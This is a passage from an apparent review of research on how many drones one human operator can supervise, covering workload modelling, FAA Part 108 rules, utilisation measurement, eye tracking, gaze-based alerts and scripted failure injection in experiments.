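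Research on ground robots gives figures between these. In *How Many Robots Is Too Many*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024) reviewed 35 non-military studies in which one person worked with several robots, up to a maximum of 20. About half of the studies examined how the number of robots affected results, but few looked for the point where extra robots stop helping. Two search-and-rescue studies proposed a fan-out of nine, although both tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, not nine. Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment suggested a plateau at six.

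### Modelling a hundred delivery drones

Regulators need evidence about much larger fleets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a project on the subject, A26, through ASSURE, a research alliance of universities. The project's report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022), begins by reviewing about 100 publications. The studies used groups of two to twenty vehicles, and none used real vehicles in missions like those companies were planning. Few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or breaches of airspace rules.

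The project originally included experiments with people, but the team dropped the experiments in 2021 to do more computer modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. The results are therefore predictions about simulated supervisors.

One model covers a supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones, each on its own route. It includes only the flights to and from the customer, not take-off, landing or delivery. The modelling program adds up the mental demands of the supervisor's tasks over a shift. Its standard method would have added the same workload for every extra drone, which the team considered unrealistic. No study had suitable data for more than about 10 to 15 drones, so the team used research on how people search a display and made the workload rise more slowly as the fleet grew.

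The team ran 355 combinations of conditions 25 times each. Workload rose with the number of drones and with the number launched at once, while the length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference. Many of the statistically significant effects were too small to matter in practice.

How the supervisor responded to problems mattered more. In the favourable version of each problem, she handed the affected drone to a specialist and went back to watching the others, so her workload rose only slightly. Her workload rose more when she had to deal with a lost radio link or a collision herself. An emergency that grounded many drones lowered her workload because she had fewer to watch.

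This points to a weakness in using workload as the measure of safety. In the model, workload also fell by 10 percent when the supervisor's mind wandered, even though she took longer to scan the drones. Low workload can therefore mean either that the job is easy or that the supervisor is neglecting it. Researchers would have to measure how long drones in trouble wait for attention to tell which.

The other model concerns a team of up to 11 drones that help fight wildfires. Some drop small burning spheres along a ridge to start controlled fires, and others survey the area. The drones have to coordinate, and the supervisor also has to talk to people on the ground. The model predicted that the supervisor would often be overloaded with only four drones. The researchers thought this was too pessimistic given their field experience, and they called for tests with real supervisors.

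The two models gave such different answers because the firefighting supervisor had far more to do for each drone. Neither answer is an observed limit. The models left out simultaneous problems and the backlog that builds up after a distraction, which are the conditions most likely to overwhelm someone supervising 100 drones.

### Watching a swarm

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) used the swarm simulator HARIS to test a much narrower ability. Thirty-four people recruited online watched a series of seven-second clips. In each clip, a swarm of 4 to 24 drones in four colours crossed the screen, and one drone vanished after two to four seconds. The viewers then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would give the right colour about a quarter of the time.

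The researchers mainly wanted to know whether one clip affected viewers' responses to the next. Small changes in swarm size had little consistent effect on accuracy. Compared with no change in size, viewers tended to report equal or higher workload after a small decrease and equal or lower workload after a small increase. When the size changed by eight or more drones, this workload pattern faded, and accuracy was lower after increases and higher after decreases.

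Experiments that compare fleet sizes should vary the order of the sizes across participants. If every participant goes from eight drones down to six, the ratings for six may partly reflect the strain of supervising eight. Longer sessions with breaks between them may weaken this effect, but the experiment did not test that.

The study doesn't show how many drones a person can supervise, because the viewers had no controls and no mission. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often report a missing drone. A person who can't name the colour of one lost drone among 24 might still run the swarm well if an alert told her which one was missing.

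### One person with more than a hundred vehicles

The largest number of vehicles comes from field trials with real vehicles. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a team in OFFSET, a programme on urban swarm tactics run by the US military research agency DARPA. At the final field exercise, one commander directed a swarm of over 100 ground and air vehicles at a military training site built to resemble a town.

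Here "supervise" meant choosing prepared tactics, watching their progress and making adjustments. The commander might order a group to surround a building, and software would assign the vehicles and plan their movements. These tactics resemble the plays in IMPACT. If 100 vehicles are carrying out five such orders, the commander follows five activities and needs to know what individual vehicles are doing only if something goes wrong.

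Adams and her colleagues estimated that the commander's workload often crossed their threshold for overload during the missions, but the commander still completed them. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm of that size with the right software. It doesn't show that the same person could respond to 100 separate requests for help, or that an ordinary operator could do the job for a full shift.

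### Why the answers range from one vehicle to dozens

| Study | People | Vehicles | Automation | Operator's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 24 pilots | 1 or 2 | None, autopilot or information by sound | Fly, search, watch gauges | Second drone worsened all tasks; both aids reduced the loss |
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang | 36 pilots | 1 or 2 | None, autopilot or failure alert | Fly, search, watch gauges | Both aids improved performance |
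| Nelson and colleagues | 24 cadets | 3 or 5 | Drones fly; software proposes routes | Approve routes, check pictures | Slower and more loaded with 5 |
| Porat and colleagues, monitoring | 5 operators | 5 to 20 | Software marks abnormal readings | Detect technical faults | About 15 |
| Porat and colleagues, control | 5 to 10 operators per test | 1 to 4 | Drones fly; cameras can lock on | Watch sites, follow vehicles | Up to 3 |
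| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 Navy personnel | 8, 12 or 16 | Missiles fly themselves | Assign new targets | Performance fell at 16 |
| *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, delivery | None (model) | Up to 100 | Drones fly and handle most problems | Monitor flights | Workload rose with fleet size; no observed limit |
| *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, wildfire | None (model) | Up to 11 | Drones fly and coordinate | Direct fire-starting and surveys | Overload predicted even with 4 |
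| Hunt and colleagues | 34 online viewers | 4 to 24 | No controls | Name a vanished drone's colour | Large increases lowered accuracy |
| Adams, Hamell and Walker | One swarm commander | Over 100 | Software carries out chosen tactics | Direct groups on missions | Missions completed, with frequent overload |

Ruff and colleagues also compared one, two and four drones, but their main interest was how the level of automation changed the result.

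An operator can handle more vehicles when automation leaves her less to do. The Illinois pilots had to fly their aircraft, while Cummings and Guerlain's operators only chose targets. But automation doesn't remove the limit. Porat and colleagues' operators struggled with three drones that flew themselves, because they still had to interpret live video from several places.

How often each vehicle needs help makes an even larger difference. In MAUVE's busier session, each drone had an unexpected event about every nine minutes. Industry experts consulted by the A26 team expected a delivery drone to have one about once a week, and to handle most of these events itself. At that rate, 100 drones would produce about 14 events a day. A supervisor could have time for all of them and still do badly because she had lost concentration during the quiet hours.

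Some of the large numbers also depend on staff other than the supervisor. The A26 scenarios include a specialist who takes over drones in trouble and another supervisor who checks that the others are paying attention. If ten supervisors with 100 drones each share these two colleagues, the ratio is 1,000 drones to 12 people, or about 83 drones per person. Researchers who report only the number of drones per supervisor leave out these additional staff.

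For these reasons, Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical. A figure is useful only if it is reported with the task, the automation, the event rate and the standard of performance. For example, before applying a limit of twelve vehicles per person to a similar system, designers need to know that the vehicles were missiles, that operators had to assign new targets, and that performance had fallen by the time there were 16.

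### What regulators accept

In the United States, the standard rules for small commercial drones allow each person to operate only one aircraft at a time, and companies that want to fly more have needed special permission. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the system for flights beyond the operator's sight as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The number of aircraft per operator that the FAA approves for one delivery company therefore applies to that company's aircraft, procedures and area, and is not a general finding about how many aircraft one person can supervise.

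The FAA proposed a replacement, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would cover package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft directly and, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, could monitor several drones at once. The proposal does not set one ratio of drones to coordinators for everyone; according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

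According to DLA Piper, the proposal's limits on fleet size apply to the company that holds a permit. They don't set a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, so a company at its limit could divide its fleet among two coordinators or twenty. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that companies with larger fleets would need a certificate, which involves closer oversight than a permit.

The final rule was still pending in late 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July, and the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had reopened public comments in January on how drones detect other aircraft and who must give way, but not on how many drones a person may supervise. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport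 official expected the final version to stay close to the published proposal.

The FAA's main argument for letting one person oversee several drones is that safety would depend more on technology than on human intervention, reasoning quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). This is reasonable if the drones can avoid collisions and land safely without help, since that person's reaction time then matters less. But it doesn't resolve the questions left open by the FAA's own A26 project, whose researchers wrote in 2022 that regulators would have to fill large gaps in knowledge before lifting the one-aircraft rule.

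Suppose a coordinator supervises 100 drones, each request for help takes her one minute, and she should be busy at most 70 percent of the time. By the fan-out arithmetic, each drone can then need help at most once every 143 minutes on average, or about once in seven 20-minute flights. If the industry's forecast of one event per week is even roughly right, delivery drones would easily meet that condition.

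But an average is a poor guide to what happens when a storm or a radio failure affects many drones at once. If 30 of them need a one-minute decision at the same moment, the last one waits 29 minutes, which is longer than the flight. An approval for a large fleet should therefore include a test of that situation, with real coordinators and a log of how long each drone waits.

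## Setting the pace of events and measuring attention

How long a drone waits for help depends on the pace of events and on what the operator is attending to when an event occurs. Experimenters can script the pace, but they have to infer attention from clicks, response times, answers to questions and eye movements, all of which can be misleading.

### Setting the task load

The simplest way to raise task load is to shorten the time between events. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control*, Mekdeci and Cummings (2009) varied this time for events that came from outside the team. To predict how busy a given pace will keep the operator, researchers need a pilot study to measure how long she takes to handle each event. Two events a minute fill 67 percent of the session if each takes 20 seconds, and all of it if each takes 30.

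Experimenters can also make each event affect more drones. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson gave each pilot 12 simulated delivery drones. Twice in every 15-minute trial, a temporary no-fly zone blocked part of a flight corridor, and either two or four drones needed new routes.

Operators can cancel out a planned difference in task load. In the MIT thesis *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) used the OPS-USERS testbed and asked people to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart expected utilisation of about 15, 10 and 5 percent, respectively. The average was 11.4 percent, with no significant difference between the groups, because people found extra work for themselves. Researchers who want to compare levels of workload should therefore check in the log that the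 levels differed.

Fast operators can also run out of events. Hart kept some targets invisible until set times, without telling the participants, to keep the load low and even. Otherwise, a fast operator could have found every target in the first of the four hours.

### Computing utilisation from a log

Researchers first have to decide which activities count as busy time. Hart counted the time an operator spent reading or answering chat messages, or had a window open for reviewing a plan, identifying a target, creating a search or approving a missile launch. Here is an invented log of ten minutes:

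| Session time | What the operator is doing | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0:40–1:10 | Changing drone 2's route | 30 s |
| 2:05–2:20 | Answering a chat question | 15 s |
| 4:00–5:30 | Searching a picture from drone 1 | 90 s |
| 5:10–5:40 | Answering a second chat question | 30 s |
| 8:20–8:55 | Arming and firing drone 4's weapon | 35 s |

The durations add up to 200 seconds, but the picture search and the second chat question overlap by 20 seconds. The operator is occupied for 180 of 600 seconds, so her utilisation is 30 percent. Counting the overlap twice would give 33 percent, and in a busy session it could give more than 100 percent.

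The average also doesn't show that the operator is busy for 100 of the 120 seconds between 4:00 and 6:00, or 83 percent. A report should give utilisation for short blocks of time as well as for the whole session.

Hart divides utilisation into required work, which is necessary for the mission, and self-imposed work, which the operator chooses. If drone 2's old route was safe, the 30 seconds the operator spent changing it were self-imposed work. Required utilisation is then 25 percent and self-imposed utilisation 5 percent.

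This method counts an open window as work even if the operator is looking at her phone, and it doesn't count monitoring. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored three to nine simulated automated road vehicles without having to interact with them.

### Does performance fall above 70 percent?

The main evidence from vehicle supervision for the 70 percent ceiling is the Navy missile experiment, but the experimenters assigned each person a number of missiles, not a level of utilisation. An operator who takes 30 seconds over a decision that others make in 20 is busier and sends her commands later, so her slowness can explain both her high utilisation and her poor performance.

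Queues would also make performance worse as utilisation rises, even for an operator who never tires or overlooks anything. Suppose that tasks arrive at random and vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. A standard formula gives the average time a task waits before she starts on it:

average wait = average task time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

For tasks that take 20 seconds on average, the results are:

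| Utilisation | Average wait | Tasks that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 s | 11% |
| 60% | 30 s | 18% |
| 70% | 47 s | 28% |
| 80% | 80 s | 44% |
| 90% | 180 s | 67% |

As the operator gets busier, the time drones wait for attention grows at an increasing rate, with no abrupt change when the operator is busy 70 percent of the time. The acceptable workload depends on how soon the drones need attention. If a drone can safely wait five minutes, an operator who is busy 80 percent of the time may be fine, whereas a drone under fire may need one who is free most of the time.

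Busy operators seem to lose some efficiency beyond the delays from these queues. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) analysed data from the 74 RESCHU participants in Nehme's thesis. Higher utilisation was associated with longer waits from inefficient attention, and including this relation made their simulation more accurate. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators working together and found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Neither result is evidence of a sharp limit at 70 percent.

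Keeping utilisation below 70 percent doesn't guarantee prompt responses. In Hart's sessions, people with more required work answered chat messages more slowly, even though average utilisation was only 11.4 percent. The 70 percent rule is useful for a first staffing plan, as long as the planner then measures how long drones wait at that level.

### Four hours with little to do

Hart's experiment shows how operators behave when a mission requires little input from them. Thirty people each supervised four vehicles of different kinds for four hours.

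Three people at a time sat in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. They had internet access, magazines, food, their own phones and one another's company. Everyone earned $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

Hart recorded the sessions on video and sorted each person's time into three categories:

| Category | What the person was doing | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|
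| Directed attention | Looking at the interface and doing nothing else | 34% |
| Divided attention | Looking at the interface while eating, talking or playing a game | 22% |
| Distracted | Not looking at the interface | 44% |

Three raters coded five of the videos and agreed completely. Distraction took the largest share of the time, but less than half, and its lead over directed attention could have been due to chance. Distraction ranged from 7 to 79 percent of the session across participants and was mostly reading, homework, email and phone use. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

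The same people did far more work than the mission required. Required tasks took an average of 1.87 percent of their time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They chose to spend another 9.53 percent asking for new plans, creating searches and editing target labels. Hart concluded that people are uncomfortable with so little work and create more, though the prize may also have encouraged the extra activity.

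People with higher utilisation found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at following moving targets, a task the software did best when people left it alone. Each additional percentage point of utilisation went with a drop of 0.64 points in the share of time that vehicles tracked their targets. Each additional point of directed attention, which means watching without intervening, went with a gain of 0.13 points.

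Overall performance on finding and destroying targets was only weakly related to directed attention. Some of the eight best performers concentrated intensely throughout, while others switched between the mission and something else at suitable moments. The scores are only a rough guide because each depended on at most four targets, two of them hostile, so one lucky search could make a distracted operator look skilful.

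The room also affected the results. An operator with no phone or companions might have watched the screen for longer or fallen asleep. A real control centre can't pause events, but the experimenters paused the simulation when participants went to the toilet, so nobody missed an event by leaving the room.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a disagreement about why people lose vigilance in monotonous work. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and give them little sense of control. Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes the problem more likely however good the display is, because it turns operators into monitors. Hart's participants were free to act and often did, yet their attention still declined. That fits Warm's explanation a little better, but the experiment didn't compare different displays or levels of automation.

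Alerts may bring a distracted operator's attention back to the task. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested people in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. A testbed could turn alerts on only after an operator has looked away for several minutes.

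### Sudden and gradual changes of pace

A session with a moderate average pace can still overwhelm the operator for a few minutes. Suppose that each event takes 20 seconds and that both of these sessions have 17 events in eight minutes:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, sudden change | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work left over at the end of the minute | 0 s | 0 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 20 s | 0 s | 0 s |
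| Events, gradual change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Work left over at the end of the minute | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 20 s | 20 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

Average utilisation is 71 percent in both sessions, but the sudden change leaves up to three times as much unfinished work, purely because of timing. If operators make more errors after the sudden change, the researcher can't conclude that surprise caused them, because the queue was also longer. A fairer test compares errors at moments when the amount of unfinished work is equal.

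The pattern of work and rest can therefore matter as much as the average workload. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis examined utilisation and the interval between work and breaks as separate factors in an air traffic control task. Drone researchers can do the same by keeping the number of events constant and moving them closer together.

The previous pace of events may also affect how people judge the current pace, as the previous swarm size affected people's judgments in Hunt and colleagues' clips. An experiment on pace should therefore measure performance at the same pace, such as two events a minute, after both a quieter period and a busier one.

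The hardest case for a drone supervisor is probably an emergency after hours of quiet. Hart's experiment can't show how people would cope with that, because the load stayed low throughout. To test this, a session needs a long quiet period in real time, followed by several problems at once. Each participant can be surprised by an emergency only once or twice, so such a study needs many more people than one with a steady pace of events.

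### Clicks and response times

Clicks are easy to record and show exactly when an operator acted, but they are a weak measure of how much the operator was watching. In Hart's experiment, the correlation between utilisation and directed attention on video was 0.434, so utilisation accounted for about 19 percent of the variance in directed attention. Some people watched carefully and clicked little, while others made many changes between long spells of reading.

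Response time is the time between an event and the operator's first action. A slow response may mean she didn't notice the event, was busy with another drone or decided it could wait. A fast response doesn't prove she was watching the mission, because a blinking button can attract her attention while she is doing something else.

In the journal article on the same low-load experiment, *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues reported that operators generally reacted faster to system-generated events over the four hours, although their directed attention declined. Practice may have made them quicker to answer prompts. A researcher who looked only at response times might have concluded that the operators were becoming more alert.

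Researchers have also used response times to estimate workload. Chandarana and colleagues used data from ten pilots to predict whether a rating would fall above or below the median on each of four scales. The predictions were 64 percent accurate for frustration and 76 percent for effort, with mental demand and time pressure in between. This is a moderate gain over guessing, which would be right about half the time.

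It may also be smaller with new pilots. Chandarana and colleagues tried every combination of measures and kept the most accurate. They also divided the data at random, so records from one pilot could appear in both the training and the test data. Because of the pandemic, the pilots watched a video feed and spoke their commands to a researcher, who entered them, so the response times included more than the pilots' thinking and acting.

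### Probes that freeze the simulation

A researcher can find out what an operator knows by stopping the simulation and asking her. Coyne and Sibley (2015) did this in SCOUT for *Impact of Task Load and Gaze on Situation Awareness*. Twenty people each completed two 20-minute missions with eye tracking. Each mission had three levels of task load, set by how often events occurred. Once during each level, the simulation paused, the software scattered the drones and targets over the map, and the participants had to put them back where they had been.

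At high load, people reconstructed the map less accurately and spent less time looking at it. Coyne and Sibley concluded that gaze might be a useful predictor of situation awareness. High load might also have made it harder for people to remember what they saw, so the result doesn't prove that looking less caused the errors. A stronger test would compare people at the same level of load to see whether those who looked at the map for longer also reconstructed it more accurately.

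A map reconstruction mainly tests the first level of situation awareness, perceiving what is there. An operator may put drone 3 in the wrong place but know that it has enough fuel and no threats ahead, while another may place every symbol correctly without realising that two drones are about to arrive at their targets together. Researchers have to add questions such as "Which drone will need you next?" to cover understanding and anticipation.

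Freezing the session also changes the task. The pause gives an overloaded operator a rest, and after the first one she may start memorising positions because she expects another test. Unpredictable timing makes the tests harder to prepare for, but she still knows they are coming. Chat questions avoid the pause and fit the mission better, although the operator can look up the answer before replying. It makes sense to use chat questions throughout a session and save a freeze for the end, so that it doesn't disrupt the rest of the session.

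### What eye tracking records

An eye tracker estimates where on the screen the operator is looking, often 60 times a second. Software groups these estimates into fixations, the short pauses in which the eye stays on one spot. Researchers can then calculate how long the operator looked at the map, how soon she looked at a new threat and which part of the screen she looked at next.

In a small pilot study with RESCHU, Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, recorded four people for ten minutes each. They got complete data from only two, a beginner with four vehicles and an expert with eight. These are the shares of their recorded gaze that fell on two parts of the screen:

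| Part of the screen | Beginner, searching a picture | Beginner, other times | Expert, searching a picture | Expert, other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4.2% | 50.9% | 1.0% | 43.9% |
| Picture search window | 89.7% | 11.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |

Between 70 and 80 percent of the gaze data came from periods when these two people were searching pictures. They hardly looked at the map then, so they could easily miss a new threat area. A sample of two is too small to show how common this is, or whether experience or the number of vehicles caused the differences between the two people, but the pattern is a good reason to analyse gaze separately for each task.

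The two people whose eye-tracking recordings failed had squinted and leaned towards the screen, and they said the text was too small. Eye trackers can therefore lose data from the people who find the interface hardest to use. If researchers leave these people out, the display will look better than it is. Researchers should report how many recordings failed and recheck the calibration during long sessions.

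Even a perfect recording measures only the direction of gaze. People concentrating on one thing can look straight at another without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In change blindness, they miss a change that coincides with a brief interruption of their view. Conversely, someone can notice a flashing symbol out of the corner of her eye without ever looking directly at it.

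Researchers can test how much gaze reveals by comparing it with what the operator does next. Suppose that 50 threat areas appear in a set of sessions, with these invented results:

| | Changed the route in time | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the threat area | 32 | 8 |
| Did not look at it | 4 | 6 |

Operators dealt with 80 percent of the threats they looked at and 40 percent of those they didn't, so gaze is a useful predictor. But they had looked at 8 of the 14 threats they failed to deal with, and an alert that appeared only when an operator hadn't looked would have missed those 8. Some of those operators may have noticed the danger and decided to accept it, which the researchers could check by asking them right after the session.

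Looking at a display for longer isn't always a good sign either. In a 2026 experiment described below, people spent more time looking at a gauge of their convoy's condition in the version where they performed worse, probably because the convoy was in more trouble and they had more reason to check the gauge.

### Switching to a drone and failing to notice it

A drone can wait because the operator hasn't noticed its problem, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be the main source of waiting in MAUVE, or because she needs time to recall its situation after working on another drone. Gaze data help to separate these delays. Suppose that the earlier log of drone 2 in the threat area also showed when the operator first looked at the drone:

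| Session time | Entry | Time since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Drone 2 enters the threat area | – |
| 10:35 | Operator first looks at drone 2 | 35 s |
| 10:50 | Operator selects drone 2 | 15 s |
| 11:10 | Operator sends a new route | 20 s |

The operator probably did not notice the problem for the first 35 seconds. During the next 15 seconds, she may have been finishing a task for drone 4 or making up her mind. In the last 20 seconds, she both recalled drone 2's situation and solved the problem.

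To measure how much switching between drones slows the operator, researchers can give her equally difficult problems with and without a switch. If planning a new route for drone 2 takes her 14 seconds when she was already working on drone 2 and 20 seconds when she was working on drone 4, the switch adds about 6 seconds. The script should mix the two cases at random so that practice doesn't improve her times in one case more than the other.

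These delays call for different remedies. At 6 seconds each, 60 switches in an hour take six minutes, or 10 percent of the operator's time. A short history of each drone's recent events could reduce that time, but it would not help an operator who has overlooked a drone for four minutes and needs an alert. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings added a measure of inefficient attention to their simulation. It combined several delays, so it is enough for predicting waits but not for choosing a remedy.

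### Alerts that depend on gaze

Alerting operators to every problem interrupts them even when they are already dealing with the problem. Eye tracking can limit alerts to problems the operator seems likely to miss. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) built a model that combined time limits, similar to those in the fan-out equation, with the operator's eye fixations. The model predicted in real time when the operator would fail to prevent damage to a drone in a hazard area.

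A simplified example shows why the two kinds of information should be used together. If drone 2 will reach a hazard area in 20 seconds and a new route takes 12 seconds to enter, the operator has 8 seconds to start entering it. An alert is probably unnecessary if she is looking at drone 2, but useful if she has been looking at drone 4 for the past 15 seconds. If she had two minutes to start, the alert could wait in either case.

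According to *Dynamic Operator Overload*, the model also worked on variants of the original task, and alerts based on it halved the damage rate compared with no alerts. This is a large practical benefit, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from eye tracking, because a simple warning whenever a drone approached a hazard might also have reduced the damage. Researchers would have to compare gaze-based alerts with alerts based only on time to measure the contribution of eye tracking.

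In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tried a simpler rule in a more realistic control room with large screens. Their 25 participants were students, most with military training. Each commanded a mission to protect a convoy, with three simulated operators controlling the drones. If the commander hadn't looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

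Everyone did one session with these cues and one without. Eye-tracker calibration failed for two people in the session with cues. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and depended on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. Scores were significantly higher with the cues overall, but only people who started without cues clearly improved. Those who started with cues did about equally well in both sessions.

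Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped both groups equally. Suppose the cues and practice each add five points. People who get the cues in their second session would gain ten points, while people who lose them would score the same as before, because practice would offset the loss. Jei and colleagues also suggest that experienced people may make better use of the cues. They recommend testing separate groups, which would show whether beginners benefit.

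It is less clear how the cues helped. After interruptions, the typical time to a first complex decision was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. For simple decisions, the typical time was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. In interviews, 88 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. Perhaps they acted on a warning without realising that the other session had lacked it, or perhaps the cues contributed less than the scores suggest. A log of what each participant did in the seconds after a cue would help decide between these explanations.

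The system tracked gaze only on the main map display, where the cues also appeared. A commander looking at another screen could miss both the event and the cue, so Jei and colleagues have begun testing sound cues. A sound reaches the operator wherever she is looking, but it also interrupts her, and she may learn to ignore it if it is often unnecessary.

Some team displays show each person where a colleague is looking. If a teammate's gaze marker rests on drone 2, the others may assume that teammate is dealing with it, although he or she may be thinking about something else. An experiment on such a display should include problems that one teammate looks at but doesn't solve, and record how long the others take to step in.

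## Making vehicles and decision aids fail

Researchers use failure injection to test whether an operator would notice a failing engine or recognize a false warning. They make a vehicle or a decision aid, such as an alert or a planner, go wrong at a scripted moment and observe the response. Most of the detailed measurements come from people who flew a single simulated drone, and there are reasons to expect some effects to be larger with several.

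### What can fail and what the operator sees

An alert can fail in two ways. A miss is silence when there is a problem, and a false alarm is an alert when there is none. Vehicles and other kinds of aid fail in different ways, so each needs its own script and measures:

| What fails | How to script it | What the operator can see | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Reduce power at a set time | A changing gauge, then a drone that falls behind schedule | Time to notice, choice of landing place |
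| Sensor | Freeze a reading or add a growing error | A believable value that conflicts with other readings | Time until she questions it, decisions based on it |
| Radio link | Stop position updates and block commands | A symbol that stops moving, commands with no effect | Time to notice, commands wasted on the lost drone |
| Alert (miss) | Start a real problem and keep the alert silent | Only the underlying readings | Share of problems found, time to find them |
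| Alert (false alarm) | Sound the alert while all readings are normal | An alert that the readings contradict | Share rejected, time spent checking |
| Planner | Propose a route through a known threat area | A finished route that conflicts with the map | Share rejected, quality of the replacement |
| Target recogniser | Put the wrong label on a picture | A label that the picture contradicts | Correct identifications with and without the label |

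The operator must have some way to discover the error. If a planner sends drone 2 through a threat area that the map doesn't show, accepting the route is not a mistake. The log should therefore also store what was on the screen at the time.

A miss involves two failures, because something goes wrong with the drone and the aid doesn't report it. The operator then has a real problem to solve, whereas a false alarm only wastes some of her time. Researchers who compare misses with false alarms should separate the time she takes to discover the aid's error from the time she takes to fix the drone.

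*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, from the FAA's A26 project, is a useful source of ideas for what to script. It includes 38 unexpected events and ten distractions for a delivery-drone scenario, which the project studied only with a computer model.

### A scripted failure, step by step

The University of Illinois simulator turns a vehicle failure into a measurable task. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes a screen with four gauges, one for each on-board system. In each gauge, a white bar moves up and down, taking 40 to 100 seconds per cycle. A failure begins when a bar drifts into a red zone.

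The pilot presses a button on the joystick to report the failure, then uses a keypad to enter which system failed and where the drone was. Separating these steps lets researchers distinguish a pilot who noticed the failure quickly but named the wrong system from one who also understood the problem.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added a 30-second time limit to each failure. If the pilot hadn't reported it by then, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded. Some failures began during simple flight and others while the pilot was inspecting a target with the camera, so the researchers could compare quiet and busy moments.

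A time limit keeps the session on schedule, but it complicates the average response time. Suppose a pilot reports four of ten failures, each after 15 seconds, and misses the other six. Her average is 15 seconds if the researchers leave out the missed failures and 24 seconds if they count each one as 30 seconds, the time limit. With the first method, a pilot who reports only the easiest failures can look fast. Researchers should state which method they use and give the detection rate beside the average.

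### Harm to the other vehicles

An operator can neglect the other drones while rescuing one that has failed. Researchers can measure this by running the same script with and without the failure and comparing how long the healthy drones wait for the operator.

Suppose drone 2's engine fails in minute 12. Over the next three minutes, drones 1, 3 and 4 spend a total of 95 seconds waiting for help. In the session without the failure, they wait 30 seconds over the same three minutes. The engine failure has added 65 seconds to the other drones' waiting, even if the operator landed drone 2 perfectly. Because operators' earlier decisions also affect these waits, researchers need to average the comparison over many operators.

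When experimenters inject a failure, they should count lost drones, collisions and violations of airspace rules as well as measuring waiting time. Few of the studies in the A26 review measured these outcomes. The count should include any that happen while the operator is catching up after dealing with the failure.

A failure on one vehicle can also keep an operator from noticing a change elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people watched video from one air and one ground vehicle. A target symbol on the map unexpectedly moved eight times, four of them as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. People noticed few of the moves, and did worst when the ground vehicle's failure competed for their attention.

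### How often, how early and with how much warning

Failures are rare in real operations, but an experiment needs many of them to produce enough data. In the 2005 Illinois experiment, each pilot had ten system failures in nine short flights. That was enough to compare aids, but the pilots knew another failure would come soon. An operator who has seen nothing go wrong for a month would probably respond more slowly.

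The timing of a failure matters because people need some experience of a working aid before they depend on it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They distinguished wrong advice, which people may follow because they trust the aid (automation bias), from missing advice, which may leave a problem undiscovered because people have stopped checking (complacency). If an experiment mixes the two, researchers can't tell which tendency a new display has reduced.

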